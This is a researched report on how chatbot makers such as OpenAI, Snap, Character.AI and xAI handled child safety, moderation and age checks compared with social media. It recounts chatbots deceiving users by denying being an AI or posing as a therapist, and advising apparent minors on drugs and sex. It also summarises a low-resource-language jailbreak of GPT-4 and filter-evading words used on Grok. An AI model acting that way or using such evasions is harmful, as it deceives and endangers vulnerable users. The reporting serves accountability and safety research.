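The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued its order against Replika, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), after journalists tested the app. Users had to give a name, an email address and a gender to sign up, but not their age. If a user said they were a minor, the app took no action and kept giving replies unfit for a child. App store reviewers had complained of sexual content, and Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns* reports that some of the complaints concerned the free version. The Garante also warned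 that Replika's main selling point, its effect on users' moods, could increase the risk to people who were already fragile.

The order stopped Luka from processing the data of anyone in Italy, and Luka blocked users there. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) records Luka's report that by 31 March 2023, 57 days after the order, it had added an age gate that required a birth date at least 18 years back, and a "cooling-off period" to stop a child who had just failed from trying again with a different date. Luka told the Garante that it did not offer the service to minors, although its terms of September 2022 had allowed 13- to 17-year-olds to use it with a parent's permission.

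Luka had also removed sexual conversations for all users. After an outcry, it restored them in late March 2023, except for people who had joined after 1 February. The users who regained them had signed up when, according to the Garante's findings, Luka was not checking anyone's age.

In June the Garante agreed to suspend its order if Luka met six conditions, including a plan to keep under-18s out. Luka replied in July that the cooling-off period would last 24 hours and that software would look for users who described themselves as minors, who would then have to confirm their age again by typing in a birth date. The Garante fined Luka €5 million in 2025 and said in a press release, *AI* (2025), that the current age checks were still deficient in several respects. For example, users could escape the cooling-off period by opening a private browser window, according to Digital Policy Alert's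 *Data protection authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million*. Luka appealed.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, then acted against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, four months after its release. Most of its complaints concerned the personal data OpenAI had used for training. But Garante (2024), a later decision in the same case, also records that OpenAI had no filter to check ages, although it intended the service for people over 13. OpenAI blocked Italian users, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted, and offered to cooperate.

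The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) required a weak age check, then a stronger one, as conditions for ChatGPT's return to Italy. By 30 April, OpenAI had to ask every user in Italy for their age and turn away those who said they were too young. By 31 May, it had to submit a plan for verifying users' ages, to keep out children under 13 and older minors without a parent's consent. It had to start carrying out that plan by 30 September.

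OpenAI met the first demand in 17 days. The law firm Lewis Silkin wrote of "lightning speed" in *At the speed of AI* (2023). ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April with a "welcome back" box (The Next Web, 2023), where users confirmed that they were over 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. New users also entered their date of birth.

Stronger age checks took far longer. When the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, it found, among other things, that the company had failed to provide age verification, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024). In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI had promised to add age verification to ChatGPT the following month. The Court of Rome annulled the Garante's decision, and with it the fine, in March 2026 over a jurisdictional dispute, without examining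 whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

OpenAI added an age question in April 2023, within 17 days of being told to, so difficulty was not the reason it had launched without one. Platforms had been asking for birth dates for years. OpenAI made the change two days before a deadline, in the country that had set it, so legal compulsion explains the change better than any lesson from Instagram does.

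The Garante took longer to penalize Character.AI. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported in July 2026 that the regulator had fined the service's maker €158,000, partly over age checks and safeguards for minors. The fine came almost four years after the service opened and was small even compared with Luka's.

### Snap gives a chatbot to teenagers

Snap had more experience with teenagers online than most companies. Many teenagers already used its app, it had offered parents a supervision tool called Family Center since August 2022, and it had watched Meta's troubles closely. It released its chatbot, My AI, which was built on OpenAI's technology, first to paying subscribers and seven weeks later to everyone.

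Much of the detail about those weeks now comes from West Virginia, which sued Snap on 5 November 2026, alleging that it had deceived families about safety and rushed My AI to minors without adequate testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026), the state alleges that the subscribers who got My AI early included thousands of teenagers, and that Snap had called early release a way to "test new features at scale". It also alleges that My AI could obtain a child's location even when the child had turned on Ghost Mode, the setting that hides it from friends. The state has not proved any of this in court. The suit goes well beyond the chatbot. The attorney general announced it the day before the anniversary of the death of a teenager who had been blackmailed with sexual images through Snapchat, according to The Intelligencer's *W.Va. Sues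 Snapchat Over Child Safety Deceptions* (2026).

But the most damaging evidence predates the lawsuit. The Washington Post reported tests of My AI in March 2023, when only subscribers had it. As the state recounts them, My AI advised a user who claimed to be 15 on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana. Another tester posed as a 12-year-old girl planning to meet a 31-year-old man, and My AI offered tips on making her first sexual encounter "romantic". In other reported tests, it denied being an AI, claimed to be a real 25-year-old man and proposed meeting a supposed 13-year-old.

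Snap responded within about three weeks, announcing on 4 April that My AI would consider the birth date on a user's account and that parents would be able to see whether and how often their teenagers talked to it. Fifteen days later, Snap released My AI to all users. Parents could not switch it off until January 2024.

A limited release is meant to expose faults like these, and Snap acted on them before the general release. But it could have limited the trial to adults. Testers posing as children found the faults quickly, and Snap's own staff could have done the same before any real child had the product. For years, social media platforms had released features to see what would happen and repaired them after a newspaper called, and Snap must have known this because it was one of those platforms.

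### What Altman told the Senate

On 16 May 2023, less than three weeks after ChatGPT's return to Italy, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law. The senators brought up social media repeatedly. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, opened by saying that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to do better with AI, before the risks became real. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) also records him saying that the industry did not have to wait for Congress. Dick Durbin said the full committee had passed four bills on the online abuse of children only the week before, after the problem had waited almost two decades for attention.

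Jon Ossoff asked Altman about children's use of ChatGPT. Altman answered that users had to be 18, or at least 13 with a parent's permission, but conceded that "people get around those safeguards all the time". OpenAI therefore tried to make the product safe for anyone who used it, and refused some things it would have allowed had it known that only adults were using ChatGPT. Altman had given an example earlier, when Mazie Hirono asked what counted as a harmful request. He said OpenAI refused all adult content because it could not reliably separate the harmless kind from the rest.

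Giving everyone the cautious version is a reasonable way for a company to protect children when it can't tell which users are children. Social media platforms had mostly done the reverse, giving teenagers the adult product. But this protection is only as good as the chatbot's refusals, which limit what it says in reply to a request, not how long a teenager talks to it, even if that is five hours a night.

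Altman's written evidence had the same limits. The children's safety section of *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) covers banned content, the detection of known abuse images and work with the education nonprofit Khan Academy, but not age checks, tools for parents or emotional dependence. Its main figure is that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. Within ChatGPT, however, only paying subscribers could use GPT-4. Free users, presumably including most teenagers, were using GPT-3.5.

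Ossoff then warned that companies whose revenue depends on screen time and intensity of use design their systems to maximise the engagement of all users, including children, often with perverse results. He advised Altman to "get way ahead of this issue", or the subcommittee would look very harshly on technology that harmed children.

Altman replied, "We couldn't agree more", and said OpenAI tried to design systems that did not maximise engagement. He said the company was so short of GPUs, the chips that run the models, that "the less people use our products, the better". He added that OpenAI did not depend on advertising or try to get people to use ChatGPT more and more, which gave it "a different shape" from social media. Klein (2023) quoted that remark the same day in Education Week, in *What the Head of ChatGPT Told Congress About AI’s Potential*, and noted that Altman gave no specific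 examples of how ChatGPT's refusals worked.

Altman was clearly thinking about social media here, though a senator had just raised it. But he used the comparison to argue that its central problem did not apply to OpenAI. He did not describe any safeguard that OpenAI had built in response to that problem, or any rule or test that would stop the company from choosing designs by how much people used them. A shortage of chips restrains a company only while it lasts. Early in 2023, OpenAI had already hired a firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this decision was controversial inside the company. Any business wants to know how many customers it has, and counting users is not the same as maximising their use. By October 2025, however, a company memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily active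 users by the end of the year.

Altman conceded that chatbots could influence people in obvious and subtle ways, and that this mattered particularly for children. He suggested that regulators might set requirements for how companies choose a system's values.

Alex Padilla said social media companies had not invested enough in moderation outside English, and he was deeply concerned that AI companies would repeat the failure. Facebook had failed in this way in Myanmar. Altman answered that GPT-4 was pretty good at a large number of languages and that OpenAI had worked with Iceland's government to include Icelandic. His answer addressed how well the model wrote in those languages, but not the other half of Padilla's question, which was whether OpenAI could spot harmful conversations in them.

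Cory Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever carry adverts. Altman replied, "I wouldn't say never." He liked the subscription model but thought there might be people OpenAI could serve only with adverts. In his written testimony, he said the company did not use people's data to build advertising profiles. That described OpenAI's practice in 2023, but neither statement committed the company to keeping it.

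## Was content moderation carried over from social media?

If chatbot makers applied any lesson from social media before they launched, it was probably content moderation. ChatGPT launched without an age check or parental controls, but it had a moderation system, which OpenAI had described in a paper three months earlier. Dave Willner, who had run OpenAI's trust and safety work since February 2022, had earlier helped write Facebook's first detailed rules on what people could post.

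### How companies moderate a chatbot

Moderation starts with a written policy. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), for example, allowed the company to respond to a violation with a warning or a change to safety settings. Social platforms had published similar rules and penalties for more than a decade, and their rules are longer. OpenAI's guidelines, by contrast, ran to just over 1,000 words in December 2025, by Carozza and Nossel's count.

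The company then trains the model to follow the policy. People or other models score sample replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind that scored well, including refusals. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* describes several methods OpenAI has since used to refine this training. Deliberative alignment trains the model to reason through the written rules before it answers. Safe completion trains it to give as much help as the rules allow instead of refusing outright. Social platforms such as Facebook can delete posts, but they had no equivalent to this training because their users write the posts.

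This also changes what a trust and safety department does. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a single team that writes the policy, influences training, tests for harmful replies, enforces the rules and looks for new kinds of misuse. A social media platform's trust and safety team mostly deals with content that already exists.

Training only makes a bad reply less likely, so companies also use classifiers, programs that score how likely a text is to break a rule. A chatbot maker can run them on the user's message and the model's reply, and block a reply before the user sees it. Social media platforms had run classifiers on posts for years, though usually after the posts were published.

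If a user keeps breaking the rules, the company acts against the account. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes automatic penalties based on thresholds, a queue of doubtful cases for human reviewers, and regular audits of the classifiers. This arrangement resembles trust and safety work at Facebook and YouTube.

Sexual images of children get separate treatment. American law requires online services to report any they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police, but it doesn't require them to search. Platforms began searching with hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprints of images. Microsoft helped develop the best-known version in 2009, and Facebook adopted it in 2011. Anthropic now uses hash-matching and classifiers on what people upload to Claude. The law explains why companies report these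 images, but searching for them is a voluntary practice for which chatbot makers could adopt the platforms' existing tools.

User reports were harder to carry over. On Instagram, other people see a post and can report it. A chatbot conversation usually has only one human in it, and if that person doesn't report a problem, nobody else will. Companies therefore have to rely much more on software to detect harmful content.

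### A moderation system built before ChatGPT

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described the classifier that OpenAI offered to its business customers and then used in ChatGPT. The classifier covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and separately flagged the worst kinds of the first three, such as sexual content involving minors. Steven Adler, who co-wrote the paper, later recalled the distress of Replika's users.

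Harmful prompts were hard to detect because they were rare. Only 0.04 percent of the sampled prompts, or 400 in a million, involved self-harm. For every million prompts, a classifier that caught 99 percent of those and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would raise 396 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 25 would be real. Rarity also makes human labelling hard to check, since a worker who marked every prompt as harmless would be right about self-harm 99.96 percent of the time. OpenAI's auditors therefore concentrated on examples that a worker or the company's classifier had judged harmful.

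To find more rare harmful examples, the researchers repeatedly ran the latest classifier over real traffic and sent people a mix of random texts, texts flagged as harmful and texts with uncertain scores. This found up to 22 times more harmful examples than random sampling. They also had to correct some crude errors. An early version labelled the words "black women" hateful with high confidence, so they added 69,000 artificial sentences to train it not to treat naming a group as an insult.

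The paper gives some evidence that the classifier's design drew on social media, since it cites YouTube's and Reddit's moderation systems as existing examples and offers a blueprint for building such systems more widely. But it also cites business customers' desire to protect their brands as a reason for moderation. OpenAI may therefore have wanted a classifier out of ordinary prudence, even though much of what it built can be traced to social media. The timing also supports the view that moderation was carried over from social media, because the classifier came before ChatGPT, before any death linked to ChatGPT and before any law aimed at chatbots.

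The platforms' data was less useful than their methods. Public datasets of labelled text, often taken from Twitter and Wikipedia, contained mostly short passages. Models trained on them did badly on the much longer texts that OpenAI's customers sent, so the researchers had to gather and label their own data.

### Who moved from the platforms

Willner's appointment is the clearest case of someone bringing knowledge about moderation to a new employer. OpenAI hired him nine months before ChatGPT came out, when it had no consumer chatbot. He left in July 2023, less than eight months after the launch. Whatever he had taught the company then depended on the rules and staff he left behind. Argyris and Schön saw this dependence as a weakness of lessons held by only a few people.

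People who knew how to make products grow came later and in greater numbers. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was unprepared to sell to millions of consumers and quickly hired thousands of people, many from technology giants that try to keep users looking at a screen. In August 2025 Fidji Simo, who had run the Facebook app, took charge of OpenAI's applications, including ChatGPT. The next month OpenAI agreed to buy Statsig, which sells A/B testing software, and gave a senior engineering post to its founder, Vijaye Raji, who had spent about ten years at Facebook. Karandeep Anand, a former Meta vice-president, became chief executive of Character.AI in June 2025.

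These people may also have brought an understanding of social media's harms. But the former platform employees OpenAI put in charge of its products had made their careers in growth. Its best-known hire from Facebook's moderation side had run one department and left.

### The labelling work in Kenya

A classifier learns from examples that people have read and labelled. Markov and colleagues mention "external annotators" but don't say who they were. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that, from November 2021, OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages for labelling to Sama, a San Francisco contractor with staff in Nairobi, Kenya. Some of the passages described child abuse, torture or suicide in detail. OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Workers told Perrigo that what they read had scarred them.

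OpenAI confirmed Sama's Kenyan staff had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content. It said Sama was responsible for their pay and mental health support, and Sama said counselling was available. Sama ended the work early, in February 2022, after a dispute over a separate project involving images.

The risk was publicly known after Facebook's 2020 settlement with its American moderators. OpenAI still repeated the mistake, and it used a contractor, Sama, that was also moderating Facebook posts from Nairobi. In May 2022, a former moderator there sued Sama and Facebook over his treatment.

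Training a classifier requires people to read a limited set of disturbing examples and may then spare others from reading more, whereas a platform needs people to read disturbing posts for as long as users write them. That difference is a good reason for OpenAI to have the work done, but it doesn't justify the pay or the poor support that the workers described.

### What the moderators weren't looking for

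In early 2025, some users developed delusions or suicidal thoughts during long conversations, but OpenAI did not see how widespread the problem was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

Those priorities fit the history of social media. Facebook expanded its work against foreign influence after Russian operatives used the platform during the 2016 American election. OpenAI's investigators were mostly watching for people misusing its services to hurt others, while ChatGPT was also harming some of its own users.

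OpenAI could have known to look for users at risk, because it had seen Replika's users become dependent on a chatbot and its own classifier had included self-harm since 2022. But Markov and colleagues defined that category as text that graphically describes or supports self-harm, which doesn't cover a user who writes that nobody would miss her. Even when a classifier works, somebody has to act on the result. Adam Raine's parents allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation.

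Privacy can't fully explain why OpenAI didn't search conversations for signs of distress, because it was already searching them for other purposes. Privacy is still a reasonable argument against such searches, since people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. The company now looks for discussions of suicide and self-harm too.

Safeguards also weaken as a conversation grows. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, after the Raines sued, that its protections could "degrade" in long exchanges. Training makes a safe reply more likely, but each reply also depends on everything said so far, and hundreds of messages can outweigh that training. Microsoft had a similar problem in February 2023, when it limited Bing Chat conversations to five exchanges. GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was better at recognising mental health problems, but Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist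 whose laboratory helped test it, said it still could not detect harmful patterns across many exchanges. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

A classifier that scores one message at a time can miss a conversation that gets worse over a month. Social media platforms had the same problem, as Molly Russell's case showed. But a chatbot maker holds the whole conversation in one place, so it can notice the pattern more easily than Instagram could.

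Moderation in languages other than English was another weakness, already known from Myanmar. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that GPT-4 was good at many languages, but OpenAI's documentation at the time warned developers that its moderation classifier had only limited support for languages other than English. Five months later Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University published *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into languages with little written material online, such as Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. When they tried each request in several of these languages, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79 percent of the requests, compared with under 1 percent in English. OpenAI addressed the weakness in September 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT launched, with a new classifier that it said did better in 98 percent of the 40 languages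 it tested.

### Grok's sexualised images

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, and since March 2025 it has shared a parent company with X, the social network formerly called Twitter. If safeguards were weak mainly because chatbot companies didn't understand social media, Grok should have had strong ones.

The fullest official account of Grok's image editing is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. From spring 2025, anyone on X could tag @Grok under a photograph and ask it to alter the picture, and the result appeared publicly in the thread. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI made editing easier by putting an "Edit Image" button on images across X, including pictures of strangers. Users found that harmless-looking words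 such as "paint" or "floss" got past the filters and produced sexualised pictures of real women and children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Press estimates were about 1.8 million. The commissioner took no position on the number, and the companies did not deny that such images existed.

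xAI did have moderation tools, and some were familiar from social media. Its filters checked for key words such as "child", and it used lists of fingerprints of known abuse images. But a fingerprint identifies a copy of an image somebody has already catalogued, and Grok was making new ones.

The companies assessed the risk poorly. xAI had rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. It never assessed the @Grok account separately because it considered the account only another way to reach existing features. The commissioner replied that @Grok differed because it showed the picture to everyone who could see the thread. A social media company should already have known that. X did not update its own assessment to cover the newer image model until March 2026, when it cited the December episode as evidence that its procedure for handling incidents worked.

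X and xAI said they began responding on 28 December, but they did not block such requests to @Grok until 8 January, or to Grok's other versions until 14 January. More than half of the Grok images that the nonprofit AI Forensics sampled around New Year contained people wearing very little. By 13 and 14 January, the share was close to 10 percent. The companies could evidently fix much of the problem quickly, so they could have prevented much of it before launch. The commissioner likewise found that they could have built in stronger safeguards at comparable cost.

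The companies argued in their defence that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. Platforms have long said something similar about posts, but Facebook users supply the photographs they post, whereas Grok made the images itself. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected the argument, found that both companies had broken the law, and recommended that they suspend the image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused to suspend it but agreed to annual outside audits. The commissioner's office cannot fine companies and has asked for the power to do so. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that xAI sued a South Carolina man in July 2026 for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse material, its first such case. At the time, xAI was also facing lawsuits that blamed the company.

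Other authorities have been slower to reach findings. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January. The investigation was still open in October, with no provisional finding of a breach. By then Ofcom had set aside the part about protecting children from pornography, after X fixed a flaw in its age checks that was not directly related to Grok. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation on 26 January under the EU's main law on online platforms, and that investigation was still open in early December. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, and AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports their claim that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok.

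The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X has produced three such assessments and that none covered Grok. One acknowledged the danger of child abuse material on X but rated its spread a low risk. Vergnolle also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had tens of millions of users, and Facebook's experience in Myanmar had already shown that such thin staffing could lead to harm.

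The failure at Grok therefore looks like a choice about priorities. It also weakens any general claim that the industry learned from social media, because the company with the most direct access to a platform's experience did worse than OpenAI, which had to hire people with that experience.

### What the companies report

Social platforms gradually began to publish figures on their moderation, and Facebook issued its first report on enforcing its content rules in 2018. Facebook counted what it removed and estimated how much harmful material users still saw. The estimate is more useful, because a company that removes twice as many posts may have become better at finding them or may have had twice as many to find.

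Researchers and politicians asked for something similar from chatbot makers early on. According to Hendrix's transcript of the May 2023 Senate hearing, Blumenthal wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. The next month, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports* that the public needed to know how people used these products, how often harm resulted and how well the companies enforced their rules.

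The companies mostly publish counts of what they have caught. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* gives totals of 75,027 for the first half of 2025 and 947 for the first half of 2024. More users, new ways to upload images and better detection could each explain part of the rise, and OpenAI notes that it may file several reports about the same person or item. Google publishes a total for its reports to NCMEC but doesn't say how many involve AI. When Canada's commissioner asked xAI how many harmful deepfakes Grok's separate app had produced, xAI said it had no reliable way to tell.

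Anthropic publishes more about enforcement. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of that year and receiving 35,000 appeals. For the second half, No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a website that collects such disclosures, lists 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful ones. About 3 percent of those appeals succeeded, which could mean that the bans were mostly right or that appeals are hard to win.

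OpenAI has once come closer to publishing the more useful kind of number. In October 2025 it estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate to be about 560,000 people. Publishing the estimate counts in OpenAI's favour, because doing so probably carried legal and commercial risks. But the estimate came from the company's own analysis, and it appeared in a blog post after the lawsuits.

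European law now requires some reporting. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* accompanies figures on user complaints, action the company took on its own initiative, appeals and the use of automated tools. The EU designed the form for services that host other people's content, and it suits chatbots poorly. For example, OpenAI had to record warnings to users as suspensions of service. Anthropic files a report under the same law.

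On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category that carries stricter duties and covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the deadline for compliance in January 2027. OpenAI will have to pay for independent audits, give approved researchers access to data, and assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to users' mental wellbeing. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* notes that the company could face fines of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

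These duties cover much of what Blumenthal asked for in 2023, and they would require OpenAI to look for the kind of distress that its investigators had missed. But they depend on companies to define their own risks honestly, and X was under the same duties when it left Grok out of its reports.

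## What led companies to add protections for minors?

In early 2025, few chatbots treated a 14-year-old very differently from an adult. Companies introduced most of their protections specifically for minors between October 2024 and August 2026. Families were suing the companies throughout that period and regulators were asking questions, so both scandal and regulatory pressure could explain the changes. Some of the work, however, may have begun before the lawsuits.

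### Character.AI and the Setzer case

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot called LaMDA as engineers at Google. They wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. That November they left to found the company that makes Character.AI. This account comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida that takes the plaintiff's allegations as true because no trial had yet tested them.

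Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, when he was 14. According to the same allegations, he talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, in conversations that became romantic and sexual, and also to a character that claimed to be a licensed therapist. Within months he was spending more time alone in his bedroom and had left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and thought social media was the cause. Sewell died by suicide on 28 February 2024.

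His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google on 22 October 2024. She later told the Senate that the company had marketed the app as safe for children aged 12 and over, and that the app had no way of alerting an adult when a child confided suicidal thoughts. She also quoted Shazeer saying on a 2023 podcast that he had wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can" (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). A podcast remark is weak evidence of what the company's staff were doing about safety, but nothing in it suggests that social media's history had made the founders cautious.

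Character.AI announced new protections the day after the suit, according to VentureBeat's *Character AI clamps down following teen user suicide, but users are revolting* (2024). It would change the model for under-18s to make sexual and other sensitive replies less likely. Every chat would include a reminder that the character was not a real person, and users would get a notice after an hour on the service. The company had "recently" added a pop-up that directed people who typed certain phrases about self-harm to a suicide prevention line.

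The company also said it had been investing in safety staff over the previous six months and had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy. That period began in April 2024, after Sewell's death but well before the lawsuit. It is not publicly known whether the company had heard of the death by then, so the hires may have been part of ordinary growth. Even so, the service had been open to 13-year-olds since September 2022, apparently without anyone in either job for the first year and a half.

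Many users hated the changes. VentureBeat quotes one who found the characters "soulless" and a paying subscriber who was ready to cancel because the company had deleted characters without warning. The safeguards therefore had some commercial cost, but the company kept them.

Character.AI let users create their own characters, and the BBC found in 2024 that some had made bots impersonating Molly Russell, the London schoolgirl whose inquest had examined what Instagram showed her. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, mentions this finding and others like it. Anyone at Character.AI who had studied social media's failures would have known her name, and a short list of forbidden names would have stopped at least the crudest of these bots.

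In November 2024 Character.AI published a safety roadmap, its second safety update in less than a month. Maggie Harrison Dupré reported in Futurism that it followed revelations about characters with suicide and paedophilia themes. The roadmap promised a stricter model for under-18s but gave no firm date. In December two Texas families sued the company on behalf of children aged 11 and 17, alleging among other things that a character had encouraged one of them to harm himself. Three days later, on 12 December, the company announced a separate model for teenagers. It said it had developed the model in the past month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). If so, work on the model began after Garcia's suit but before the Texas one. Parents got their first tool in March 2025, a weekly email showing how long their child had spent on the service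 and with which characters.

None of these changes limited how long teenagers could talk to characters. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that under-18s would lose access to open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit as the date approached. They would still be able to make videos and stories with the characters. The company also said it would introduce a new system for checking ages.

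Character.AI explained that news reports and regulators had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). That month, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, had been questioning seven companies about chatbots and children since September. The day before the announcement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a bill to bar minors from AI companions.

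The ban is the best evidence that Character.AI's thinking changed. If the company had believed its only problem was bad replies, it would have kept improving its filters. Instead, it accepted that the activity itself might be harmful and gave up about 10 percent of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE, although no law in force required it to. But the decision came a year and a week after Garcia's lawsuit, and the company cited questions about chatbots, not anything it had learned from Instagram.

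Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at Berkeley, feared that the ban itself might lead some children to harm themselves when they suddenly lost a companion, and she asked California to issue a public warning. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that the company said it had consulted specialists in teenagers' online safety, reduced the hours gradually and offered users mental health resources. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for the families, told Nolan that the ban was a good first step but left the features that foster dependence in place for adults.

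A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The suits came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) noted that the agreements were "in principle" and still needed court approval. Because the cases ended before trial, no jury weighed what the company had known or when. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

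### OpenAI and the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him harmful information over the last months of his life and offered to help him write a suicide note.

OpenAI answered in court on 25 November. It called the teenager's death a tragedy but said that his conversations, read in full, showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and trusted people, and that he had described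 asking people around him for help and being ignored.

The 100 referrals are weak evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards worked. OpenAI had already acknowledged that they could weaken in long conversations, so ChatGPT might suggest a hotline early on and still give a harmful answer many messages later. NBC News reported that OpenAI's defence also cited its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission. That argument is awkward for OpenAI because it had never checked whether teenagers had permission.

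OpenAI explained its reasons most fully in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which it published on the day the Raines sued. It wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to speak sooner. It admitted that it had historically set one ideal way for ChatGPT to behave with all users, and said it had begun adding protections for known minors as the product grew. It promised parental controls "soon".

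A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said parental controls would come within a month, as part of a 120-day plan for work that had "already been underway". OpenAI released them on 29 September. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set quiet hours when ChatGPT won't work, switch off features such as voice and memory, and get an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that parents can't read the conversations.

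On 16 September, between OpenAI's promise of the controls and their release, Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified with Megan Garcia at a Senate subcommittee hearing, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which had helped OpenAI develop the controls, according to The Star, also testified. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), he thanked the senators for examining chatbots' "threat to child safety", so the organisation was criticising the industry while working with one of its leading companies. The same day, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) announced a plan to estimate which users were under 18. OpenAI said it would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when its principles conflicted.

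Next, on 18 December, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company summarises them as four commitments: to put teen safety first, encourage support in the real world, treat teens like teens, and be open about how the system should behave. This was a real change from having one ideal behaviour for everyone. Six weeks earlier, lawyers had filed seven more suits against OpenAI, most of them concerning adults.

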